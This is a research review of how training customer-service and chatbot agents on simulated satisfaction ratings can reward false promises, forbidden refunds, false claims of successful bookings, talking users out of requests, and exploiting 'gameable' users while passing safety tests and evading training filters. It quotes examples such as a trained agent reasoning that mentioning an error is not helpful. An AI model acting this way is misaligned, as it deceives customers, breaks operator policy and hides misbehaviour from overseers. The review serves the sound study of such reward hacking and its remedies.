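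The trained 7B agent scored 10.07, its supervised version 9.64, and the agent trained on the principles alone 10.21. Gao and colleagues report only totals, so the lost points may come from broken rules or a clumsy follow-up question.

They also trained a 7B agent with standard GRPO, which they describe as giving feedback only on the outcome. This is the closest they come to training on satisfaction alone. The agent reached a rating of 2.67, almost as good as the full system's, and a logic score of 9.56, about the same as the supervised version's. Their discussion of this run doesn't mention vouchers. If the agent had started to break rules on a large scale, its logic score would probably have been lower, but a moderate rise in violations could easily go unnoticed because the score also covers other items.

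Results from other businesses are also somewhat reassuring. Gao and colleagues ran the trained agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. For retail and airlines, a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state, so a wrongly granted refund counts as a failure. The 7B agent reached the correct state 23.7% of the time in retail and 28% for airlines, up from 18.4% and 22% for the supervised 7B model. The 14B agent improved by 4 and 6 points. So training on food delivery didn't make the agents carelessly give things away elsewhere. But these agents had trained with the voucher penalty and the principles, and the database check doesn't detect promises an agent makes to a customer.

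### Other training runs

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used a simulated customer's rating as the training reward and also reported how often the agent broke the operator policy, though several came close.

The nearest comparison is a customer-service model from ByteDance, built by a different team from the one at Meituan and described in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Its reward uses no simulated customer. A language model rates each reply from 1 to 5 for dialogue quality, which includes empathy, natural expression and proactive service. It also scores policy compliance and tool use, and a checklist written for the individual case adds a further score.

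The training had two stages. The first used only these measures of good service, and the second added penalties for invented facts and for "critical business risk". A reply counts as a business risk if it admits that the platform is liable, misstates the agent's role, promises too much, or disparages a person or merchant. Promising too much is close to making a false promise, but most of the 1,000 test cases for business risk concern admissions of liability.

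The next table shows what the first stage changed in three models.

| Model | Dialogue quality | Policy compliance | Business risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.67 → 4.05 | 3.05 → 3.60 | 15.0% → 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.71 → 4.08 | 3.23 → 3.68 | 16.8% → 17.9% |
| Unnamed commercial model | 3.81 → 4.25 | 3.43 → 4.15 | 11.1% → 13.6% |

Business risk went up in all three while the quality of service improved. One would fear such an increase, but the increases are small. The judge that detects business risk agreed with human experts in 91.7% of cases, so its errors could be larger than the changes. Policy compliance also improved, presumably because it was part of the reward. A model can evidently get better at following the written policy in general while getting slightly worse at avoiding a few costly statements.

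In one published example of the problem, a user asks about a missing "Gold Coins" section in an app. After the first stage of training, the model's reply explains the absence with an invented system policy and guarantees that risky workarounds will succeed. After the second, the reply mentions optimization tests and is noncommittal.

Gao, Shen and colleagues also repeated the second stage with single parts of the reward removed. Without the penalty for business risk, the risk rate was 16.2% instead of 8.7%. Without the dialogue-quality term, which rewards pleasant service, it was 10.8%. In both this study and the Meituan runs, removing the explicit penalty was followed by more of the unwanted behaviour, and removing the reward for pleasing the customer didn't reduce it. Both rewards also contained other terms for good conduct, which may have helped limit the unwanted behaviour.

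By contrast, the emotional-dialogue study by Zhu and colleagues rewards improvement in the simulated user's state but doesn't measure violations. In the scenes where the user presses the model to give up a boundary, all 15 models they tested scored below zero, meaning the user ended up in a worse state than at the start. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from −21.4 to +0.2, on a scale where 100 is the success point, but the score doesn't show whether the model learned to refuse more warmly or softened the boundary. There was at least room for warmer refusals, because in the dialogues that Zhu and colleagues sampled, models often held the boundary rigidly, with little comfort or explanation, or sent long, polite replies that missed the user's concern.

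Other papers on service and sales agents report different pairs of measures. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains a sales agent with simulated buyers and tracks both how many of them buy and a compliance score. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewards a customer-support agent for accurate and complete statements, reduces that reward when the agent breaks a rule, and counts the violations. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) reports higher satisfaction among real users of an e-commerce agent and fewer transfers to human staff.

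A reward that favours misconduct doesn't always produce more of it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies service agents under the opposite pressure, where the company profits if the agent denies a customer something they are owed. It counts a false denial as a lie only after checking that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. When the test was used for training, rewards aligned with the company's interest didn't raise the rate of lying beyond noise, and training for honesty lowered it. Some of the models rarely lied under the business incentive alone. As with concessions, reinforcement learning has little to amplify if the behaviour rarely occurs.

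The clearest evidence that a reward based only on another party's reaction can corrupt a model comes from research on persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to change a listener's beliefs and found that rewarding the outcome alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. It explains that the reward favoured whatever strategy moved the listener most, whether honest or dishonest, which closely resembles the argument about satisfaction. Clearer guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took conduct into account made the models better behaved and more persuasive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe a related problem in models that compete for an audience's approval.

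These results don't carry over directly to service agents, because a persuader has no operator policy and a change of belief isn't a satisfaction rating. But they suggest that Meituan's turn-level principles and ByteDance's compliance scores may have restrained behaviour that a reward based only on the rating would have encouraged.

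## How else can an agent raise its rating without solving the problem?

An agent can sometimes raise its rating just by what it writes, without issuing a voucher, which would cost money and leave a record. The simulated customer gives the rating as soon as the conversation ends, before any refund has reached the customer's account or any flight has left. The rating therefore reflects what the customer expects to happen, and much of that expectation comes from what the agent has just written.

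Suppose the blender customer would rate a paid refund 5 and no refund 2. The agent writes that the money will arrive on Friday, and the customer thinks this is 90% likely. The expected rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, whether or not the agent has used the refund tool. A false promise therefore raises the expected rating by 2.7 points over an honest refusal, almost as much as the 3 points gained from a forbidden refund.

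### A refund the agent couldn't pay

The refund promise that the judge missed comes from a dialogue that Gao and colleagues present as an example of firm rule-keeping. Their trained 7B agent talks to a blunt, impatient customer who disliked a meal of puttu (steamed ground rice) and egg curry. When the agent asks what was wrong, the customer says the puttu was dry and the curry tasted off, and demands a fix or the money back. The agent suggests a voucher, which the customer rejects. The agent then asks for a photo, but the customer refuses and repeats the demand.

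The agent keeps to its rules until it writes that it will "proceed with your refund request". When the customer tells it to be quick, it replies, "I will initiate the refund process immediately". The customer rates the conversation 2 out of 5.

The agent's instructions rule out refunds and forbid promises it can't keep. According to a note on the output format, a refund is impossible because there is no refund action.

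Gao and colleagues praise the agent for resisting pressure to grant an unauthorized refund, and they describe the ending as passing the request on for standard review. This reading is plausible, since the agent may report issues to its team. But "initiate the refund process immediately" is a strange way to describe a review, and the agent never warns the customer that someone might turn the request down. It also doesn't tell the customer that it can't authorize compensation without evidence, though it notes this in its private reasoning.

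The published scores barely reflect the promise. The voucher count for this dialogue is zero, and the dialogue received all 12 points for logic when it should have received 11 at most. It received 26 of 28 points for communication. Two of those 28 points are for not promising too much, and the agent may have lost exactly those two, but Gao and colleagues report only the total.

They contrast this dialogue with one by a 14B agent trained only to imitate service dialogues. This customer also dislikes the food and eventually asks for a straight answer about getting the money back. The agent replies that it can't process a refund but may be able to help in other ways if the customer sends a photo or more details. It gets a rating of 1, a logic score of 8 and a communication score of 22.

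So the agent that told the truth about the refund did worse on all three measures. The promise may not be why, because the honest agent also apologised several times without offering anything, which Gao and colleagues criticise. Still, anyone comparing the two agents by score would choose the one that made the promise.

The judge that scores single turns during training caught the plain refund promise in the dialogue with the late order. But earlier in the same dialogue, the agent tells the customer, "we'll update you once it leaves the restaurant". Service agents in this system can only reply within the current chat, and their instructions forbid them to say they will get in touch. The judge still gave that turn full marks for business rules and for general quality, which is the principle that covers false promises.

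Suppose a refusal leads to a rating of 1 and earns full marks from the judge, while a promise raises the rating to 2. With ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the refusal turn scores 0 + 1 = 1. The promise turn scores 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 if the judge gives it zero and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if the judge misses it. Training would then discourage blatant promises that the judge catches and reinforce vague ones that it misses.

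We don't know whether this happened, because Gao and colleagues don't count promises before and after training. The puttu dialogue shows that a trained agent can still make a false promise, but not that training taught it to.

The simulation doesn't check whether the agent keeps its promises, even those the instructions allow. The customer with the cold pudding only wanted the restaurant to hear about it, and the agent said it would report the problem immediately, which the instructions permit. But the agent can only chat or issue a voucher, so it cannot send a report, and the rating of 3 is based only on its promise.

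### A booking tool that always fails

In an older experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simulated satisfaction without a separate score for good conduct. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. In one of their four settings, the agent runs a booking service for flights, hotels, restaurants and events. The booking tool it calls always returns an error, and the user sees only what the agent writes.

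In each round of training, the agent holds 160 conversations, each from a different starting point, and a language model rates the agent's replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The ten best-rated conversations count as a thumbs up, the ten worst count as a thumbs down, and the other 140 are not used. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then makes replies like those in the top ten more likely and replies like those in the bottom ten less likely. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that companies collect from users for free.

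This selection can spread a rare habit quickly. If the agent falsely claims success in 1% of conversations, a round contains 1.6 such conversations on average. If these get the best ratings, they make up 16% of the positive examples on average. In GRPO, a false claim in one group doesn't displace good replies in another.

The agent learned three ways to avoid the bad rating that came with reporting an error:

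- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It talked the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.
- It carried on as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details.

Problematic behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme with further training. It also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

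In one example, a user wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali, but the flight search fails. Williams and colleagues asked the untrained and trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The untrained model planned to apologise for the error. The trained model planned to praise Bali's beaches and offer general travel information, and wrote, "Mentioning the error is not helpful."

This experiment is close to the one missing from the more recent literature. The reward was the simulated rating, the agent's instructions forbade it to give ticket details without a successful tool call, and a language model checked how the agent handled a failed call. The penalty in the break-even condition was zero, so hiding the error earned more reward whenever it led to a higher rating, however small the gap.

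However, the setup pushed the agent in that direction. The agent's instructions made a great user experience the primary goal and pointed out that users wouldn't know about an error unless the agent mentioned it. The model that rated the replies was told that the user doesn't like errors. And because the tool never worked, an honest agent never had a real booking to report. Williams and colleagues accept that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be, and the experiment is convincing on that narrower point.

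The habit also carried over between tasks. Williams and colleagues trained one model only on conversations in which users ask whether to try something harmful, such as gambling or smoking. When they gave it the booking task, it consistently lied about the bookings. A company that trains an agent on complaints might therefore also need to check how it handles bookings.

### Misconduct aimed at a few customers

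In the booking task, every user has the same blind spot. In another of the four settings, where a chatbot acts as a therapist, users differ in what they reward. Some, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", want the chatbot to approve of a harmful habit such as overspending, while others want it to advise against the habit. The chatbot also sees notes on each user, with hints that the gameable ones are gullible or too dependent on it.

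Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

The chatbot can also learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

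A service agent could sort its customers in the same way, since Rigid Pursuit customers reveal their type by turning down the first voucher. If an agent made false promises to three quarters of a group that made up 2% of its customers, and to nobody else, its overall rate of false promises would be 1.5%, which a developer might take for noise. Breaking the rate down by customer type would reveal the problem, and this is easy in a simulation because the developer wrote the customers' prompts.

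Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) followed up on this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the three settings other than booking, with half the users gameable. They measured how much more each model exploited gameable users than other users, and compared that gap with the model's size.

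Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between model size and the gap was −0.84. They exploited them more when users asked for advice about a harmful action (+0.81) and when users asked political questions (+0.72).

In the therapy setting, larger models earned high ratings without encouraging the habit, which fits the earlier point that a skilful refusal narrows the rating gap. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and how openly users reveal what they want. The therapy chatbot has notes describing the user's character, while in the other two settings the chatbot has to infer what users want from how they write. Service agents usually have to infer this too, so a more capable agent may not be safer. However, the models in the study were small and mostly from 2024, and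 the booking result has no comparable follow-up yet.

### Filtering and safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data throughout training. This didn't help much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, even for a therapy chatbot that remained harmful, so the tests would have misled a developer who relied on them.

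The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried screening with a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tested using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

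In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from learning to claim success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the Bali example, the reasoning of a model trained with the filter included a plan to suggest other dates or destinations and steer away from "immediate flight options". The filtering model still let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

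In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed for a different reason. It detected harmful replies well, and the conversations it let through were much milder than what the trained model later produced. The model seems to have learned from borderline examples which behavior earned better ratings, and then taken that behavior further. A developer who read the filtered training data might find little wrong with it.

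The second failure is more worrying for a service agent because better detection alone wouldn't fix it. Suppose a filter removes every explicit refund promise but keeps "I'll see what I can do about your refund", and customers rate that reply above a clear no. The agent might then learn that hinting at a refund raises its rating, and start promising refunds outright. A reward that penalizes the promise itself would at least discourage this, provided the judge detects the promise.

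### Letting the customer see what happened

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) change when the customer gives the rating. Their main test is an online shop with a chatbot. A simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the shopper has to ask about the features. The shopper then buys one of the products or nothing.

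They measure how well the shopper did with what they call true utility:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price the shopper paid

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,500 and the shopper pays $2,000 for another one with 8K, true utility is 0.75.

Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots in the usual way. A large language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations before learning whether the purchase had been a good one. As training went on, the shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell below zero, meaning that the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. Satisfaction and utility also diverged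 in tests with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

In their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the shopper makes a choice, a language model simulates what happens next, and only then does the shopper give feedback. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback are

before the outcome: Σ b(s | conversation) · U(s)

after the outcome: Σ P(s) · U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K, and U(s) is what that state is worth to the shopper. The shopper's belief after the conversation is b, which the chatbot can change by making things up. P is the probability in the simulation, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. A false claim can still lead the shopper to buy the wrong television, but it can no longer make that television look right when the shopper gives feedback. This works even if the simulation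 is imperfect, as long as the chatbot's claims can't affect its errors.

With this change, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and true utility ended above zero. The chatbot in the television example now said that none of the products had 8K. Liang and colleagues also used a general benchmark for avoiding made-up statements to test models trained only on the shop. The original model scored 0.44 on average, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight 0.50.

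They then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people, who shopped in the same invented store using replies the chatbots had generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
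|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had misled many of them. Their first ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility. Real people also gave good ratings to advice they later regretted, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to simulated customers. The purchases were imaginary, though, and people spending their own money might have asked more questions.

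### Would hindsight stop a service agent from giving in?

Simulating what happens after the conversation should work well against false promises. In the puttu dialogue, the simulation could move forward a week and tell the customer that no refund had arrived. The customer gave a 2 while still expecting the money, and would be unlikely to give a higher rating without it. In the booking task, the user would arrive at the airport without a ticket.

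Developers of service agents may not need a language model to simulate the outcome. The simulation already records which tools the agent called and what they returned, so a program can tell the simulated customer that no refund was paid or that the booking failed. This is also safer, because a language model that read the conversation might treat the agent's promise of a refund as true and simulate the money arriving on Friday. The agent would then be rewarded for an empty promise.

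Hindsight is less effective against an agent that talks customers out of what they wanted. A user who has decided not to go to New York, for example, never finds out that the booking tool was broken. In the shopping study, participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. To judge such an agent fairly, customers would need to be told what it left out, such as that flights were available or that the search had failed.

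Rating in hindsight also doesn't protect the operator from a forbidden refund. If the shop actually pays the blender customer 60 euros on day 44, the customer is pleased that day and still pleased a week later. Liang and colleagues define true utility as only what the shopper gains or loses, so this refund would count as a success. After the outcome, the rating for the false promise drops from 4.7 to 2 or less, while the honest refusal stays at 2 and the paid refund stays at 5. An agent with a refund tool might therefore learn to pay forbidden refunds instead of falsely promising them.

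That could still make the problem easier to control, because a database check catches forbidden payments more reliably than judges have caught false promises. If developers combine hindsight with a database check and a large enough penalty, a false promise no longer earns a good rating, and a forbidden payment loses the agent more reward than it gains. The studies by Gao, Williams and Liang and their colleagues don't test this combination.

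## Do simulated customers rate refusals as real customers would?

Under the break-even condition, conceding earns the agent more reward than refusing when the rating gap is worth more than the expected penalty. In training, the simulated customer's ratings determine that gap. If they differ from real customers' ratings, the agent can learn to be too firm or not firm enough.

With a weight of 1, a penalty of 0.5 and a judge that catches every violation, conceding earns more reward than refusing if the simulated blender customer rates the refund 5 and any refusal 2. If real customers would rate a well-explained refusal 4, refusing would earn more under their ratings. The simulated ratings would then teach the agent to give refunds where a good explanation would have earned the customer's goodwill.

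A simulated customer can also rate refusals too highly. If it gives every polite refusal a 4 where real customers would give a 2, the agent learns to refuse, as the operator wants. But the agent gains little from refusing well, because a clumsy refusal scores about as high as a careful one. The developer also overestimates how satisfied real customers will be.

The main question for training is whether simulated customers misjudge refusals more than they misjudge concessions. Three studies from 2026 compare simulated customers with people in detail, but none reports this. General generosity does less harm. If the simulated customer adds half a point to every rating, the gap between refusals and concessions stays the same, and GRPO subtracts the group mean anyway. The exception is at the top of the scale, where a concession already rated 5 can't go higher, so generosity raises only the ratings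 of refusals.

### People and models rating the same conversations

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. Each participant read a description of the customer and the goal, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Language models answered the same survey about the same conversations.

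GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average for the models, gave overall scores that were higher than the participants' by about 18% of the scale, or 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-level scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. This makes it hard to predict how it would rate a refusal, since a refused customer may have had a pleasant conversation without getting what they wanted.

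The survey could help answer this question. People could report that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy issue that it had clearly explained. Those who chose this answer had received a refusal and, by their own account, a clear reason for it. In 81% of these conversations, the agent passed τ-bench's automatic check. But Zhou and colleagues don't report the average overall rating that these people gave the agent, or the average that the models gave it in the same conversations. Comparing the two would show whether models overrate refusals. To see whether people's and models' ratings differ by as much when the agent wrongly gives in, one would also need both sets of ratings for those conversations.

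The participants' messages suggest that people take bad news less gracefully than models do. Some called the agent's position ridiculous and asked why it couldn't waive a fee. GPT-4o, playing the same customers, used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. It also changed its request or approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and a customer who readily moves on to another request is easier to refuse. However, these figures come from matching words across all messages, so they don't isolate reactions to a refusal.

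Asking the simulated customer to be more difficult made it less like a real one. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages with emotional words fell from 1.3%, which matched the human rate, to 0.7%. Its overall resemblance to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

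Writing like a customer and rating like one also seem to be separate skills. Of the 31 models in the study, Claude 3 Haiku gave survey answers closest to people's, although its writing style resembled theirs least.

The human ratings are imperfect too, because the participants were playing a role and lost no money when the agent refused a refund. Real customers may be angrier, and if so, the models' ratings are even further from real customers' ratings than the study suggests. The chat window also showed participants some of the agent's tool calls, which real customers wouldn't normally see.

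### Do simulated customers lose interest as real ones do?

A participant with an assigned goal can't show whether a real customer would have given up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore uses real purchase decisions. They come from a Chinese matchmaking service that uses a language model to sell to parents acting on behalf of their adult children. Of 2,790 conversations with real customers, 793 ended in a verified payment.

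Chen cut real conversations off at several points and had a language model, prompted with the parent's profile, write the parent's next message. Chen then used another prompt to sort each real and simulated message into one of five stages, numbered 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. Both messages follow the same history, so the agent's behaviour can't explain a difference between them.

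The main test covered 374 conversations. Parents who never bought anything were resisting in 25.1% of the real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and were considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price.

Chen then told the simulator that the parent might be uninterested or impatient, or might not respond. The table shows how many stages too far along the simulated parents were, on average.

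| Simulator's instructions | Parents who didn't buy | Parents who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Play this parent | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Play this parent, who may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

The new instructions brought the average error close to zero, but the difference between the two groups barely changed. Chen concludes that prompting had only moved the error from the non-buyers to the buyers.

That conclusion seems too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the groups. Suppose two conversations are identical so far. One parent has privately lost interest and writes "busy", while the other asks about the price. A perfect simulator has only the shared history, so it would write each reply half of the time. Its replies would look too keen next to the first parent's and too reluctant next to the second's, even though the mix was right. The second row of the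 table fits this pattern. The first row doesn't, because the simulated parents were too far along on average. The bias under the ordinary prompt is therefore probably real.

The study covers conversations in which customers say no to an agent, and it doesn't measure satisfaction. Its closest match to the blender case is the moment after the agent has answered an objection, when real customers were considering a purchase in 26.6% of messages and simulated ones in 43.6%. If simulated customers are just as receptive when a shop explains a refusal, they will consider the discount on a quieter blender when many real customers would have closed the chat, and their ratings of refusals will be too high.

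A persona such as Meituan's Rigid Pursuit customer, who accepts only a refund, can produce the opposite error, rating refusals lower than real customers would. A developer could mix such customers with more flexible ones until the average rating matches that of real customers. Individual ratings could still be wrong in ways that matter in training, such as high ratings for explanations that real customers find irritating.

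*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The study measured how often the agent succeeded, but not how satisfied people were or how they reacted to refusals. With American participants, success rates differed from those with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of difficulty. On tasks the agent had solved in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with 39% of people. On tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8%. The researchers had picked those last tasks after only five failed attempts each, so selection probably explains part of that result.

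Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The average difference in success rates was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. If ratings vary similarly, an agent could learn to be appropriately firm with one group of customers but not with another.

### Changing only the simulator

Simulators may disagree with each other as well as with people. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from retail, airlines, telecoms and banking. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer.

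The agent's success rate varied much more in some businesses. In retail, the agent solved 88.6% of tasks when Gemini 3.5 Flash played the customer and 58.8% when GPT-5.4 mini did. For airlines, its success rate ranged from 64% to 92%. The agent attempted each task only once with each simulator, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions. The customer violated them in 24.4% of the dialogues in which the agent succeeded, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, so a developer who tracked only task success would probably miss it.

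Two rarer faults would matter more for a satisfaction rating. Some simulated customers abandoned their goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome that their instructions ruled out. Such customers accept refusals too easily. Others made things up. In one telecoms task, the customer said that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure. If this customer had been asked for a rating, it might have rewarded the agent for a repair that never happened.

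The study shows that results from one simulator may not hold for another, even with the same agent and tasks. It includes no ratings or human participants, so it can't show which simulator is most realistic.

Scores based on a simulated customer's mood also depend on which model plays the customer. Zhu and colleagues scored 15 models on their emotional-dialogue benchmark, EIBench, with two different simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each of these two models scored higher when it also played the user. On a scale where 100 is the success point, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 23.3 with itself as the user and 14.4 with Qwen3-Max, while Qwen3-Max scored 20.6 with itself as the user and 14.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

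Apart from this bias, the two EIBench simulators ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Zhu and colleagues then had 42 people play the user. Each person talked to two anonymous models side by side and picked the one that had handled the scenario better. Over 4,416 comparisons, the human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

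The published correlations are encouraging for broad comparisons between models, but they cover all kinds of scenes together. A simulator could rank the models well overall and still be wrong about refusals. The participants also had to consider the scenario's goal, such as holding a boundary, as well as how the conversation made them feel, so they were judging more than their own satisfaction.

### The instructions decide whether a refusal can score well

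In EIBench, the simulated user updates its levels of anger and trust after every reply. The instructions limit each change to 8 points, or 10 in extreme cases:

- A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points.
- A reply that deals concretely with the user's concern is worth 3 to 5.
- A reply that clearly shifts the user's stance is worth 6 to 8.

Bad replies raise anger and lower trust by about as much as good replies do the reverse, and repeating the same strategy helps less each time. The final score averages the progress on anger and on trust, so a refusal can still score well.

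In one scenario, a customer asks for a full refund 35 days after buying a product, under a policy that allows 14 days, and threatens to leave bad reviews. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model repeats the 14-day rule almost word for word. The customer's anger ends at 91 and trust at 8, for a score of −0.81. The trained model asks what went wrong and learns that a feature is missing. It offers to log a request for a fix and to give the customer credit for the wasted time. Anger ends at 52 and trust at 58, for a score of +0.38.

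Zhu and colleagues say the offer fits the policy, but they don't print the full instructions for this scenario, and the score depends only on anger and trust. Depending on what the shop allows, a credit for a product the customer can no longer return may be a reasonable gesture or effectively a partial refund. The model also only writes messages, so no credit reaches the customer and nobody receives the request. The dialogue shows that a refusal with an alternative can score well, but an offer the agent had no authority to make could have earned the same score.

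In another EIBench scenario, the user has a second-best outcome. The model plays Wei, and the user is Wei's friend Lin, who has fallen out with Sam, a mutual friend. Lin wants Wei to agree that Sam was out of line and to act on it. If Wei won't, Lin wants to hear that she wasn't overreacting. Wei can therefore refuse the main demand and still leave Lin calmer. But this second option also makes it tempting to take Lin's side, which Wei's instructions advise against until both sides of the story are known. The score has no separate check for whether Wei takes sides too early.

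A Rigid Pursuit customer at Meituan has no such second-best outcome, so it would probably give a poor rating to the credit that calmed the EIBench customer. The same refusal can therefore be rated well or badly depending on a few lines the developer wrote about the customer before training began.

Wang and colleagues, who use a simulated emotion score as the reward in RLVER, make this dependence explicit. They give each simulated user a hidden intention and a description of the replies that will raise or lower the user's mood. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants agreement that they are not at fault. In another 66, the user wants a critical analysis of the underlying problems. Agreement should raise the reward in the first group and may lower it in the second, although both groups use the same reward formula.

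These studies don't show whether training made the agents more likely to agree with users. Wang and colleagues found that praise and "deep empathy" became more common during training, while advice stayed rare. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view as well as restating the problem and understanding hidden intentions, so the increase could come from better listening, more agreement or both. The published results don't separate these, or show whether the agents sided with users who were in the wrong. Zhu and colleagues don't measure whether agreement increased either.

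In RLVER, Wang and colleagues also compared their normal simulated user with a stricter one that revealed less about what it wanted. When both received the same replies, the normal user's mood improved after 52.4% of them and the stricter user's after 33.1%.

Agents trained with the stricter users did worse than normally trained agents. On the standard test, they scored 66.4 out of 100, compared with 79.2, when agents wrote out their reasoning before each reply, and 19.8, compared with 61.7, when they didn't. The normally trained agents did better even when tested with the stricter users, scoring 59.6 compared with 44.7 with written reasoning, and 47.7 compared with 25.9 without it.

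Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users give a weak model too little positive feedback to discover what works. The stricter users were also more secretive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. Still, the comparison is a reason not to train a service agent mainly on Rigid Pursuit customers, because if every refusal gets a 1 or a 2, the agent has few chances to learn which refusals customers might accept.

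### Simulators trained to act like people

Most of these simulators are general-purpose models with a prompt. Zhou and colleagues also included four models fine-tuned to play users or to sound more human: CoSER-8B, UserLM-8B, HumanLike-7B and HumanLM-opinion.

The four specialized models scored between 61.6 and 72.8 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with people's survey answers. The 27 general-purpose models scored between 68.8 and 78.3. The specialized models also had trouble staying in the customer's role. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these models can't follow complex role instructions well enough.

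Comparing HumanLike-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it was fine-tuned from, comes close to isolating the effect of the extra training. HumanLike-7B scored 72.8 for agreement with people's survey answers and Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.3, so the training made no clear difference to how well its ratings matched people's. But the agent's success rates with HumanLike-7B were further from its success rates with people, with an average difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

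Training a better rater may still be possible despite these results, since sounding human is a different goal from predicting customer satisfaction. Zhou and colleagues propose fine-tuning simulators on a separate collection of human conversations and testing them with other users and tasks. Chen suggests training on real conversations with customers who lost interest, or adding a separate model to control how cooperative the simulated customer is.

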